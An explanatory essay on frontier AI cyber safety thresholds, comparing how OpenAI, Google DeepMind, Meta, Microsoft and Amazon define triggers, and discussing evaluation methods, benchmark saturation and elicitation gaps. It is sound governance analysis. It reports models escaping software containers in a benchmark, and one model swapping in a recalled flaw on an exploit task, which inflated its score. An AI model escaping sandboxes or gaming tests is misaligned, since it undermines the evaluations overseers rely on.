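# Do AI cyber thresholds based on full autonomy trigger too late?

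## What a cyber capability trigger is and what it can be set on

AI developers such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have published policies that promise stronger safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of hacking skill. Some of these levels describe a whole cyberattack that a model carries out without human help, and others describe a single skill, such as finding a flaw in software. Some people argue that levels based on whole attacks come too late, because people working with a model could do serious harm well before the model can do everything alone. Others argue that almost every new model reaches the levels based on single skills, so reaching one is weak evidence of danger.

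Such a policy is usually called a frontier safety framework, where "frontier" means the most capable models of the day. In it, a developer identifies the kinds of severe harm its models might cause, sets capability levels for each, and explains how it will test for those levels and what safeguards will follow. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) originated in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge that Microsoft and fifteen other developers made in May 2024. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) is a useful comparison for hacking in particular. The Forum is an association of AI developers, each of which has published a framework that lists advanced cyber threats as a key risk.

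A trigger, or threshold, is a stated level of capability that obliges a developer to act once a model reaches it. The Frontier Model Forum also discusses thresholds based on computing power, which are the easiest to measure, though more computing power does not always bring more risk. Risk thresholds, such as a maximum likelihood of a given amount of damage, use the right quantity but depend on estimates that nobody can yet make reliably. Outcome thresholds are based on how much a model would contribute to a particular attack scenario. Most cyber thresholds use capability as a compromise between what developers can measure and what they worry about.

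### What a trigger obliges a developer to do

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical. High covers capabilities that significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and Critical covers those that open a new route with no ready precedent. When a model reaches High in cybersecurity, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse in place before releasing it outside the company. It must also protect the model from theft, and guard against the model's own misbehaviour before using it on a large scale internally. At Critical, safeguards must be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. OpenAI has not yet specified which safeguards would be sufficient at Critical, and its rule is to halt further development of any model that reaches that level until it has.

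Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a Critical Capability Level (CCL) as a capability level at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nothing is done. The company sets each level by identifying the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and the smallest set of abilities it would need. Once a model reaches the cyber level, Google DeepMind releases it to outside users only after an internal body has accepted a safety case, which is a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. For misuse risks such as hacking, this condition does not apply to internal use or further development. Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds, which are meant to be triggered before a model reaches a CCL.

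Microsoft grades its models as low, medium, high or critical risk. If a model is graded high or critical, Microsoft reviews it further, then applies safeguards until a repeat assessment grades it low or medium. If Microsoft cannot reduce the risk to that level, it has committed to pausing development and deployment.

Developers may loosen these obligations in response to what competitors release. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the situation had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the overall risk of severe harm did not rise meaningfully. Google DeepMind also considers other public models, because its own release probably adds little risk if an equally capable model is already available with few protections. A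 trigger can therefore fire on time and still lead to weaker safeguards than the developer originally planned, if a less careful rival has already released a similar model.

### The stages of an attack

An intrusion into an organisation's computers normally runs through a sequence of steps, which security specialists call a kill chain. Published models of the chain differ in how they divide it, but in general terms it goes like this:

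- **Reconnaissance.** The attacker gathers information about the target: its staff, its software, and which of its machines face the internet.
- **Finding a way in.** This may be a flaw in software, or an employee whom the attacker can trick with a fraudulent message.
- **Exploitation.** The attacker writes or adapts code (an exploit) that turns the flaw into control over a machine. Many attacks use known flaws that the target has failed to patch. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to those who could fix it, so no patch exists.
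- **Establishing a foothold.** Malicious software keeps the access open and lets the attacker send further commands.
- **Spreading.** The attacker obtains higher privileges and moves from the first machine to more valuable ones, while trying to stay hidden from the people who monitor the network.
- **Effect.** The attacker steals data, encrypts files for ransom, or disables a system.

A component skill is one ability used in an attack, such as finding a flaw, writing an exploit or moving between machines. End-to-end autonomy means carrying out the whole attack, from being given a goal to achieving it, without a person directing the steps. A model can be fully autonomous at one skill without having end-to-end autonomy. For instance, it might find and exploit a flaw unaided but then fail to find its way through the network behind it.

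Uplift is how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. A model can provide a large uplift without much autonomy, since supplying the one step an attacker could not manage may turn a failed attack into a successful one. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to look for such bottlenecks and warns that they can occur at any stage of an attack. A developer that sets its trigger on one skill is therefore assuming that this skill is the bottleneck.

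The size of an uplift also depends on the baseline, and developers use different baselines even though their terms are similar. Microsoft compares a model with the tools and information currently available, including models that anyone can download. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) used the AI technology and tools of 2024 as its baseline, while the April 2026 version uses a world without generative AI. If free models improve, a new model that is no more capable than they are offers no uplift by Microsoft's measure, but its full uplift still counts against a baseline without generative AI.

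### What the tests measure

Developers rely on several kinds of test, and each bears on a different one of these concepts.

A capture-the-flag task (CTF) is a self-contained hacking exercise with a checkable answer, often a hidden piece of text that a solver can read only after breaking in. These tasks test component skills, such as breaking a cipher, attacking a website or finding a memory error in a compiled program. They are easy to repeat, and developers can make them harder as models improve. The Frontier Model Forum lists some weaknesses. The tester tells the model exactly what to look for, whereas a real attacker faces a much vaguer situation. Published solutions may be in the training data. Scores also depend on elicitation, which is the effort testers make to bring out all a model can do, using tools, prompts and computing power. Developers do this differently, so their results are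 hard to compare.

A cyber range is a simulated network on which testers can try a multi-step attack. The model has to explore the network, break into a machine, gain privileges, move to other machines and reach an objective, so a range tests whether it can combine its skills. Of the common tests, ranges come closest to testing end-to-end autonomy. Elicitation is a problem here too, and the Frontier Model Forum adds that ranges may contain no defenders. Success on an undefended range doesn't show whether the model would get past a security team that was looking for it.

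Uplift studies measure how much a model helps people. In a typical design, one group attempts a hacking task with the model, another attempts it with a search engine or other existing tools, and the researchers compare the results. Such a study can find a large effect from a model that would never finish a range alone. A model might also complete an easy range while adding almost nothing to what a skilled professional can already do.

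No single result settles whether a model has crossed a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers weigh several kinds of evidence together, but says it is still unclear which combination is enough. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, OpenAI says that some of its tests can help show that a model is below a threshold, but that a good score on them does not establish that the model is above it. The company has sometimes treated a model as above a threshold because it could not rule this out. It also regards a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model might do in real use. The wording of a trigger therefore does not fully determine when it fires. For example, a level defined by whole attacks may fire on strong results in tests of single skills, if those results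 leave the developer unable to rule out that the model could carry out a whole attack.

### What current thresholds say about whole attacks and skills

In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum collected its members' cyber thresholds. It found that they typically concern either substantial help to people with little expertise or attacks that a model runs from beginning to end. Nearly every company also treats finding zero-days, a component skill, as a major marker. Several mention hardened targets, meaning systems patched, monitored and configured to resist attack, but there is little agreement on how much protection a system needs to count as hardened.

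Several of the underlying documents have changed since. Google DeepMind published its current version on 17 April 2026 and left the cyber wording unchanged. Microsoft issued a new version in February with the same four grades. Meta replaced its framework on 8 April and announced the change in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level. It repeated its definition of that level unchanged. Eleven days later, it said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the whole framework.

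| Level | Whole-attack part | Component-skill part | Human role | Source of wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | "automating end-to-end cyber operations" against reasonably hardened targets | Automating the finding and exploiting of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | Not specified | OpenAI, April 2025 |
| OpenAI, Critical | Devising and executing "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks" on hardened targets | Working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" for many hardened, critical systems in real use | Sets a high-level goal for the attack; no part in the exploits | OpenAI, August 2026 |
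| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1 | Enough help with "high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm "at severe scale" | None | Receives the help | Google DeepMind, April 2026 |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | "Automated end-to-end compromise" of a company-sized network with best-practice protection | None | None stated | Frontier Model Forum, January 2026; Meta revised its framework in April |
| Meta, Cyber 2 | None | Automated discovery and "reliable exploitation" of critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can patch them | None stated | As for Cyber 1 |
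| Microsoft, High | Meaningful uplift in carrying out "highly disruptive or destructive cyber-attacks" | Given as examples: new chains of zero-day exploits, complex malware | Attacker of low to medium skill | Frontier Model Forum, January 2026; Microsoft revised its framework in February |
| Microsoft, Critical | New and effective strategies against hardened targets | Identifying and exploiting "major vulnerabilities" | Well-resourced expert for the strategies; low-skilled attacker for the vulnerabilities | As for High |
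| Amazon | None | Discovering new, "high-value vulnerabilities" and automating their exploitation | Attacker with roughly undergraduate-level knowledge | Frontier Model Forum, January 2026 |

Only Amazon's threshold is based purely on skills. Taken alone, Meta's Cyber 1 comes closest to the opposite, but Meta also has Cyber 2 and a third outcome for large-scale fraud and scams. Anthropic's entry in the Forum's list also mixes the two, since it covers the ability to "significantly enhance or automate" sophisticated destructive attacks and gives zero-day discovery as an example.

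Both OpenAI levels join a whole-attack condition and an exploit condition with the word "or", so a model reaches a level by meeting either one, and the whole-attack condition can never delay the trigger. A model that automates the discovery and exploitation of relevant flaws has reached High, even if it cannot yet carry out a whole attack. The High definition is looser still, because its main clause is about removing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, and "including by" introduces the two forms of automation as ways of doing that. The complaint that full autonomy comes too late therefore does not apply to High as OpenAI wrote it, but a narrower complaint might. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High wording vague and objects that models may greatly strengthen human attackers before they automate anything.

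Critical is different because its exploit half is itself extremely demanding. The model must produce working zero-day exploits of every severity, for many hardened systems, without human intervention. So a trigger set on a component skill can be hard to reach, and the history of Google DeepMind's cyber levels shows that one set on full autonomy need not be.

Google DeepMind (2024) included two cyber levels in the first version of its framework, published in May of that year. "Cyber autonomy level 1" meant fully automating opportunistic attacks on organisations with limited security. "Cyber enablement level 1" meant enabling an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks, such as disrupting national infrastructure. The autonomy level referred to complete attacks without human direction, but on easy targets that people with limited expertise could already attack by themselves. Google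 DeepMind worried that automation would make such attacks far cheaper and possible at scale.

In February 2025 Google DeepMind redefined the autonomy level in terms of cost. A model now reached it if someone could use it to "drastically reduce the cost" of end-to-end attacks on poorly defended organisations, with full automation as one example of how. The enablement level became an uplift level, which a model reached if its help with high-impact attacks cut their overall cost by a factor of ten or more. Then in September Google DeepMind (2025) announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest governance. Only the single uplift level in the table remains. It is based on how much expected harm the model adds at severe scale, with no separate test for autonomy and no fixed cost reduction. A model that only automated small opportunistic break-ins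 would have reached the 2024 autonomy level, but would reach the present level only if the total damage was severe.

Meta has moved in a similar direction. Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the test is whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario that could produce a catastrophic outcome. A model could presumably meet that test by supplying one important part of an attack, even where the outcome is the takeover of an entire network. In its earlier framework, Meta committed to stop development if a model reached the critical threshold and the company could not mitigate the risk. The matching sentence in the new version omits that commitment and refers only to a table of measures.

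### Which harm is meant

Whether a trigger is late depends on which harm it is measured against, and developers differ widely in how severe that harm must be. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI deliberately chose a high bar so that the gravest risks get proportionate attention, and it says its other safety measures address many lesser harms.

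OpenAI's legal framework sets a much lower harm threshold. It counts a risk as systemic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. The financial figure is at least a hundred times smaller, yet the accompanying cyber levels are nearly the same. Tier 2 closely follows the High definition but adds a reference to uplift for small organisations, and Tier 3 repeats the Critical definition almost word for word.

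OpenAI's two levels also cover different routes to harm. At High, OpenAI is concerned that automation will increase the volume of existing kinds of attack and upset the balance between attackers and defenders, so that the total harm could be severe even if no single attack is. At Critical, it fears a catastrophe caused by one actor, for example through an attack on military or industrial systems. Google DeepMind has a lower category for "significant" harm that falls short of severe, but so far applies it to weapons of mass destruction and to risks from AI research and misaligned models, not to hacking.

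A trigger's lead time is the time between its firing and the point at which serious harm becomes possible without new safeguards. It depends on which of these bars applies. A ransomware attack that cost a group of hospitals $2 billion would be far below severe harm in the Preparedness Framework but well above the financial bar in OpenAI's legal framework. If a model made such an attack possible a month before it reached High, the trigger would be a month late by the legal framework's bar but might still be early by the Preparedness Framework's.

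## The case that a trigger set on full autonomy fires too late

Attackers use a model for the steps that they cannot manage themselves, or cannot manage quickly enough. They have no need for it to do the rest. People who think that a trigger set on end-to-end autonomy fires too late start from this point, and their argument has five steps:

1. Serious harm requires only that a person and a model complete an attack together.
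2. A person can supply the steps that the model lacks.
3. So serious harm becomes possible before the model can do every step.
4. Safeguards take time to build after a trigger fires.
5. So a trigger that fires only when the model can do every step fires too late.

Suppose a gang of fraudsters can research a company, trick its staff and encrypt its files, but nobody in the gang can write an exploit or move through a network unnoticed. A model with those two skills would let the gang carry out the attack, even if the model can't trick staff. More generally, a person and a model can carry out an attack together once at least one of them can do each step, while full autonomy requires the model to do every step alone. As the model gains skills, the joint attack becomes possible no later than the autonomous one, and it becomes possible earlier whenever the last step the model learns is one the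 person could already do.

Few triggers require full autonomy in this strict sense. The clearest example is California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by an organisation that evaluates AI models, reproduces the law's definition: a cyberattack counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". An attack that destroyed $2 billion of property would do enough damage to count, but it would fall outside this clause if a criminal directed the model through each stage. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is wider, covering models that significantly lower the barriers for attackers. Among company thresholds, the half of OpenAI's Critical level that concerns whole attacks comes close to the strict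 sense, as did Meta's Cyber 1.

### Who has made the argument

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz made an early version of this argument in December 2023, when OpenAI published the first draft of its framework. In *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework*, he wrote that "Critical thresholds seem too high", and he suspected the same of the High level in cybersecurity. At the time, OpenAI allowed itself to release models graded Medium, which could at least double the speed of important hacking tasks. A model reached High if it could develop exploits against hardened targets without human intervention, or could execute a detailed attack plan it was given.

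Mowshowitz imagined a model between these two grades. It would let many people with ordinary technical skill carry out high-value exploits that had been beyond them, but only with repeated human help. He was unsure whether releasing such a model would be responsible, and wanted at least a cautious approach. He was firmer about Critical, writing that "the time to stop is before you hit critical".

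SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, also told OpenAI that the levels in that first version were "often substantially too high", though its example came from biology. It added that a model just below every threshold might be more dangerous than a model above only one, unless the developer left very large safety buffers. A safety buffer is a deliberate gap between a warning level and the capability level the developer judges dangerous.

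In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, published in February 2025, Raman, Madkour and colleagues at Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity proposed placing thresholds where a model causes a "substantial" increase in risk, which leaves a margin before the increase becomes "severe". They thought the margin especially important for models that anyone will be able to download, and suggested a threshold halfway to the level of a human expert as an example. Their cyber threshold includes models able to "assist in the creation of novel and/or highly sophisticated attacks", so it can fire while people still do much of the work. However, they define "substantial" only as greater than detectable, so it is unclear how early such a trigger would fire.

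OpenAI's April 2025 revision drew the same objection. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* faulted High for overlooking help to human attackers and added that Critical "sounds extremely high". Mowshowitz had asked OpenAI to stop requiring exploits for "all software projects" at Critical, and the new version referred to "many" hardened systems instead. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, he still called the cyber levels "essentially unchanged" and repeated his worries that High was too high and that Critical would follow quickly.

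### Assisted attacks and the limits of human labour

It is hard to dispute that a person and a model can attack together, but this makes harm newly possible only for attackers who lacked some step. Skilled groups broke into well-defended companies long before language models existed. For attackers who were already capable, the question is how much more harm a model allows, which calls for a measure such as attacks per month or damage per attack.

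*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a later report from SaferAI, uses such measures. Its nine models of cyber risk each divide attacks into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. The researchers estimated how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much harm follows. They found that AI made attacks more effective, faster and able to reach more targets, through mechanisms that differed between risk models. All four quantities can rise while a person still directs the attack. The estimates depend on AI models' benchmark scores, and the researchers describe the work as an initial attempt. The report makes the claim about assisted attacks plausible but does not document actual harm.

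A developer could also define its threshold by such a measure. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a limit on how much a model may raise the likelihood that cybercriminals use it to cause a given amount of economic damage. That limit would apply whether the criminals direct the model or let it act on its own, but the likelihood is hard to estimate.

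The best reply is that autonomy could increase the scale of attacks. The Frontier Model Forum argues that the expertise and availability of human operators limit assisted attacks, whereas autonomous systems could work continuously on many targets at once. On this view, people working with models cause ordinary harm and autonomy makes it severe, so a trigger set on autonomy is well placed.

If attackers have H hours available in a month and each intrusion takes h hours of human work, they can attempt H/h intrusions. A group with 1,000 hours can attempt ten intrusions a month at 100 hours each. If a model takes over nine-tenths of the work, the group can attempt a hundred, which is a large increase well short of full autonomy. But if severe harm required 10,000 intrusions a month, the human work would have to fall to six minutes per intrusion, which is effectively full autonomy. The limit on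 human labour therefore loosens gradually, and how late an autonomy trigger fires depends on how many intrusions it takes to do severe harm.

Two things weaken the reply. First, the total number of hours grows if more people become able to attack, and Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) describes this as the main significance of the models' growing skills. The Frontier Model Forum leaves open whether thresholds should count the combined effect of many novices or only what one actor could do. Second, some attacks need very little human work per victim. NotPetya, the 2017 malware that the Forum lists among historical catastrophic attacks, spread between machines by itself. A small team that used a model to write one such program would not need the model to run the operation.

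The early steps of the argument therefore hold for harms of around a billion dollars, since a modest number of assisted intrusions, or one very damaging one, could cause that much damage. They are less certain for OpenAI's threshold of hundreds of billions. To settle this, researchers would need to know how many human hours an assisted intrusion takes, how fast that number is falling, and how much damage a typical intrusion does. Records of real incidents would be better evidence than tests, because real incidents involve defenders.

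### What skilled attackers gain

The Frontier Model Forum observed in February 2026 that companies generally write their cyber thresholds around people who lack a necessary skill. The companies' frameworks contain little about highly skilled and well-resourced groups, although these groups "may be most capable of enabling the greatest harm".

Unlike a novice, such a group already knows how to run an operation from beginning to end, so a model's ability to do the same may add little except speed. The group often lacks a supply of unknown flaws, or enough specialists to look for them. In one scenario in Meta's earlier framework, a model finds and exploits flaws that would take a team of human experts a month or more to find. A model that could do only this would be far more useful to an intelligence agency than to a beginner. OpenAI gives a related reason for its Critical level, which is that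 novel operations, including those that use new zero-days, are generally the most serious threat because they are "unpredictable and scarce". A model that supplied experts with zero-days would make such operations less scarce, even if people ran the rest of the attack.

OpenAI defines its biology thresholds partly by who uses the model. The High level concerns what a model enables a novice to do, and half of the Critical level concerns what it enables an expert to do. OpenAI's cyber levels describe what a model automates or which bottlenecks it removes, without specifying a user. OpenAI may have intended the cyber levels to cover every kind of user, but they include no explicit test of whether a model makes an expert much more dangerous.

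There are exceptions. METR's survey includes a policy from the coding company Magic that treats a model as a sign of danger if it cuts a malicious expert's cost of finding zero-days at least tenfold. Microsoft's Critical level also mentions a well-resourced expert. At the other extreme, xAI noted in its framework that outside testers had found its models still below a human professional at chaining many exploits together, so it relied on its basic refusal policy to prevent cyber misuse. But a model that can't replace a professional may still make one considerably more dangerous.

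The Frontier Model Forum suggests that companies might worry less about skilled groups because these groups may get less immediate value from the tools and may pay more attention to international norms. The second reason is weak for criminals. The first is probably true for some steps and false for others. It should be tested with uplift studies in which professionals attempt realistic tasks with and without a model, and researchers record time, cost and the number of targets reached as well as success. A test that counted only successes would show no uplift for a professional who succeeds either way.

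### How long safeguards take

The fourth step is that a developer needs time after a trigger fires. OpenAI more or less concedes this in its framework, which says that reliable safeguards for coming models will require "a new level of planning and coordination across the company". The Frontier Model Forum describes some of the risks in question as so fast or irreversible that developers may have no time to react once harm begins. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) justifies triggers on the grounds that they help developers avoid both building safeguards too early and adding them too late.

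But a delay in building safeguards does not necessarily expose anyone to harm. If OpenAI finds before release that a model has reached High, its own rule requires it to hold the model back until the safeguards are ready. As long as OpenAI follows that rule, the delay hurts the company rather than the public. It has also committed to start work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold. In December 2025, according to Axios, it warned publicly that its upcoming models were likely to reach High, which suggests it was not waiting for a formal finding.

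The delay is dangerous in a narrower set of cases. Someone could steal an unreleased model before the developer has secured it, new tools could make a model more capable when it is already in use, or a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) could be public. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* regards hacking as relatively low-stakes when customers reach the model through the developer's servers, because the developer can withdraw the model and people will probably notice small-scale misuse before large-scale misuse occurs. Raman and colleagues point out that developers cannot effectively recall public weights.

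Critical is harder to defend in this way, because its safeguards must be in place during development. Mowshowitz objected in 2023 that a developer that stops once a model reaches Critical has already created a model with critical risk. OpenAI would presumably reply that it also takes extra care with models forecast to reach that level. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found little about forecasting in the 2025 version and considered the first version better on this point.

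If people can do serious harm with models that have not reached the trigger, those models may already be on sale without the stronger safeguards. The trigger would then be late even if the developer could build every safeguard in a day. Slow building extends the time that these models go without the safeguards. To measure how much longer, one would need the dates on which a developer began work on a safeguard, first showed that it held up under attack, and first had a model that needed it.

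### What tests fail to bring out

The trigger also fires late because developers act on measured capability, which tends to be an underestimate. OpenAI tests with its most capable settings, a version of the model that rarely refuses, and the best tools currently available, but acknowledges in its framework that the result is only a lower bound. Mowshowitz explained in 2023 that no small team of testers, however skilled, can elicit everything that the whole internet will find after release. SaferAI expected that within a year of a model's release, there would be better ways to prompt, train and equip it than its evaluators had tried. If a model crosses a threshold in March and testers only find the right method in June, the trigger is already three months late when anyone begins to act on it.

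This applies to every capability trigger, including those set on component skills, so by itself it is no argument against a trigger set on full autonomy. But it probably affects that trigger more, because a model fails a test of a whole attack if it gets stuck at any one step. A single badly chosen tool can therefore hide an otherwise complete ability. A real attacker who saw the model get stuck could help it past the obstacle.

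Some errors can make a trigger fire too early. Capture-the-flag tasks and undefended cyber ranges are easier than attacks on real companies, so success on them can exaggerate what a model would achieve in a real attack. The results give a lower bound only on performance under test conditions. A trigger also fires earlier when OpenAI treats a model as having reached a capability level because it cannot rule that out.

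Advocates of earlier triggers propose correcting for the shortfall. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* recommends adding a safety buffer to the measured result, based on a cautious estimate of what better elicitation would achieve. Raman and colleagues describe a statistical version for uplift studies, in which a developer can require that the average measured uplift, or more strictly the upper end of its confidence interval, be below the threshold. The stricter rule protects against noise in a small study but not against a method that nobody has tried yet, so a developer would also need a buffer.

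Developers could find out how big the buffer should be by using today's tools to retest a model they tested a year ago and seeing how far its scores have moved. SaferAI recommended a similar policy and pointed to Anthropic's commitment at the time to repeat its tests every three months. In its framework, OpenAI says only that it will reassess its evaluations as needed.

### Whether a lower tier already covers assisted attacks

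Even if the argument so far is sound, a late trigger does little harm when an earlier one has already fired. The Frontier Model Forum notes that several companies use tiers, and that the lower ones bring in safeguards well before risk becomes intolerable. This is a good answer to much of the criticism of OpenAI's Critical threshold. A model that can carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from a single instruction should have reached the High threshold long before, and OpenAI should already be restricting misuse.

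This answer was much weaker in 2023. To reach High, a model then had to develop exploits unaided or execute a whole plan, so the assisted attacks that worried Mowshowitz could fall under Medium, and OpenAI could release the model. The looser 2025 definition allows OpenAI to rate a model High even if it only helps people, though whether to do so is a matter of judgement.

The remaining complaint about Critical concerns the protections that only Critical brings, chiefly those that apply during development. For these protections, the distance between High and Critical matters. Mowshowitz observed that in the first version, a model that met both conditions for High, rather than just one, would be almost at Critical. The tiers have also been close in time, with only about eight months between OpenAI's public warning about High and its statement about Astra and Critical.

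A lower tier also has to cover assisted attacks without covering every detectable effect. Raman and colleagues want wide margins but still reject classing any detectable effect as intolerable, partly because this would punish developers for testing carefully. A ten per cent improvement on a single measure such as accuracy might be detectable without being significant. They would respond to small gains like this by testing further and investing in safeguards before the gains become substantial. They also accept that cyber may need a less rigid threshold than biological weapons, because patching software is often quicker and cheaper than building physical defences.

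## The case that a trigger set on component skills fires all the time

If a trigger set on full autonomy fires too late, a developer could instead set one on a skill that attackers need earlier, such as writing an exploit. The objection is that such skills are common. Defenders need them too, and test scores for them rise with almost every release. A trigger set on them would soon fire for every new model and no longer help anyone tell a dangerous model from a harmless one.

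Most parts of this argument appear in the AI companies' own documents. In the system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI wrote that capture-the-flag tasks cover only "isolated technical skills", and it did not consider even excellent scores on all three of its main cyber tests enough for a High rating.

A month later, OpenAI said in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that it was planning as though each new model could reach High. This was prudent, but a developer that expects every model to reach a threshold learns little when one does.

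### How fast the scores have risen

GPT-5 scored 27% on OpenAI's set of capture-the-flag tasks in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI counts a task as solved if any of twelve attempts succeeds, so the score measures what a model can do at least occasionally. In April 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 had saturated the set, meaning it scored too close to the maximum for the test to measure much further progress.

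OpenAI then put together 63 harder tasks that GPT-5.3-Codex had rarely solved, even with a lot of computing power. In July, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.7% on them. It retired the set in September, in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

Cybench, a public set of 40 professional-level tasks from four hacking competitions, has a similar history. The best scores rose from roughly 10% to 82% in about 18 months, according to *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026). In April 2026 Anthropic ran 35 of the tasks on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had withheld from general release largely because of its hacking skills. The model solved every task on all ten attempts. Anthropic concluded in the model's *System Card* (2026) that Cybench was no longer informative enough about the most capable models.

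Results on other tests of component skills have been similar. The scores below come from the developers, the sandbox study and *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of published results. The earliest score is in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026).

| Test | Task | Earlier score | Later score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
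| CVE-Bench | Find and exploit flaws in web applications | 90%, GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | 93%, GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | OpenAI; *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* |
| CyberGym | Reproduce known flaws in open-source software | 67%, Claude Opus 4.6 | 83%, Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic |
| SandboxEscapeBench | Break out of an isolated software container | 56%, Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 100% at least once, Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* |
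| ExploitBench | Turn known flaws in a browser component into exploits | About 70%, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100%, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*; OpenAI |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how a program functions without its source code | 68.7% within four tries, GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.2% within four tries, GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI |

Some of these scores probably overstate the models' ability. In one ExploitBench task, Astra could not exploit the flaw it was given, so it recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI took this as a sign that old flaws in the training data had inflated the result.

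Saturation can also hide differences between models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview performed similarly on several nearly saturated tests, but newer, harder tests showed that Mythos Preview was much better at writing exploits. A trigger set on the older tests would have fired for both models despite this difference.

Near the top of the scale, small differences in score can determine whether a trigger fires. OpenAI uses CVE-Bench to judge whether a model works consistently. It found GPT-5.3-Codex, which scored 90%, consistent enough for High, but not GPT-5.2-Codex, which scored 87%. OpenAI ran only 34 of the benchmark's tasks, so three percentage points amount to about one task. The two models differed much more on OpenAI's cyber range, where GPT-5.2-Codex completed 53% of the scenarios and GPT-5.3-Codex completed 80%.

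The scores rise partly because models can gain hacking skill without developers aiming for it. The Decoder reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, regards this skill as a by-product of broader gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding. A model that is better at programming will usually be better at hacking too, though GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, only matched its predecessor on the capture-the-flag tasks.

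### Tests that still separate models

Models have saturated some tests of component skills, but others remain hard. OpenAI's Sandbox Bench asks a model to exploit 22 pieces of software similar to those used in its internal systems, nearly all through zero-days. Astra succeeded on ten of them and GPT-5.6 Sol on one. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) found that some kinds of task in human competitions were also still hard for the best models in mid-2026, including new mathematical cryptography and flaws that depend on precise timing. It draws on live play as well as published test results.

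Even Cybench used to separate models well. In *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), four models that anyone can download solved between 17.5% and 27.5% of Cybench tasks, even with ten attempts per task, so none of them would have set off a trigger at 80%.

Tests that combine several skills can saturate too. *Cochise* (2026) describes a simple program that lets a model attack a practice network built like a badly maintained small company's. Both models tested took over the whole network in three of five runs, which left little room to measure further progress. Replacing component tests with easy practice networks would so only postpone the problem.

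A developer can keep making the tests harder, but the trigger then mainly measures progress since the last model. OpenAI chose its 63 tasks because an earlier model rarely solved them, not because anyone who could solve them could cause a particular harm.

### What a higher score means

Whether a trigger fires can also depend on which test of a skill it uses. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) entered GPT-5 in elite capture-the-flag competitions, and in one of the year's hardest it finished 25th, ahead of 93% of the human entrants. GPT-5 would have set off a trigger based on beating most human competitors, but not one based on solving half of OpenAI's professional tasks, on which it scored 27%.

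The jump to 76% is also hard to interpret. The security company Irregular tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on its own challenges and found it similar to GPT-5 or slightly weaker. The newer model solved nine of 17 medium challenges and none of the six hard ones, while GPT-5 had solved eleven and one. OpenAI attributes much of its own 76% result to compaction, a technique that lets a model keep working after it fills its context window. Irregular did not make full use of compaction, so it may have underestimated the model. But it is also possible that the model's ability to work for longer had improved more than its hacking skills.

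OpenAI's Fouad Matin told Axios in December 2025 that the main reason for concern was the models' ability to work for long periods. This makes brute-force attacks possible, in which an attacker tries one option after another. But he said such activity "would be caught pretty easily" in any defended environment.

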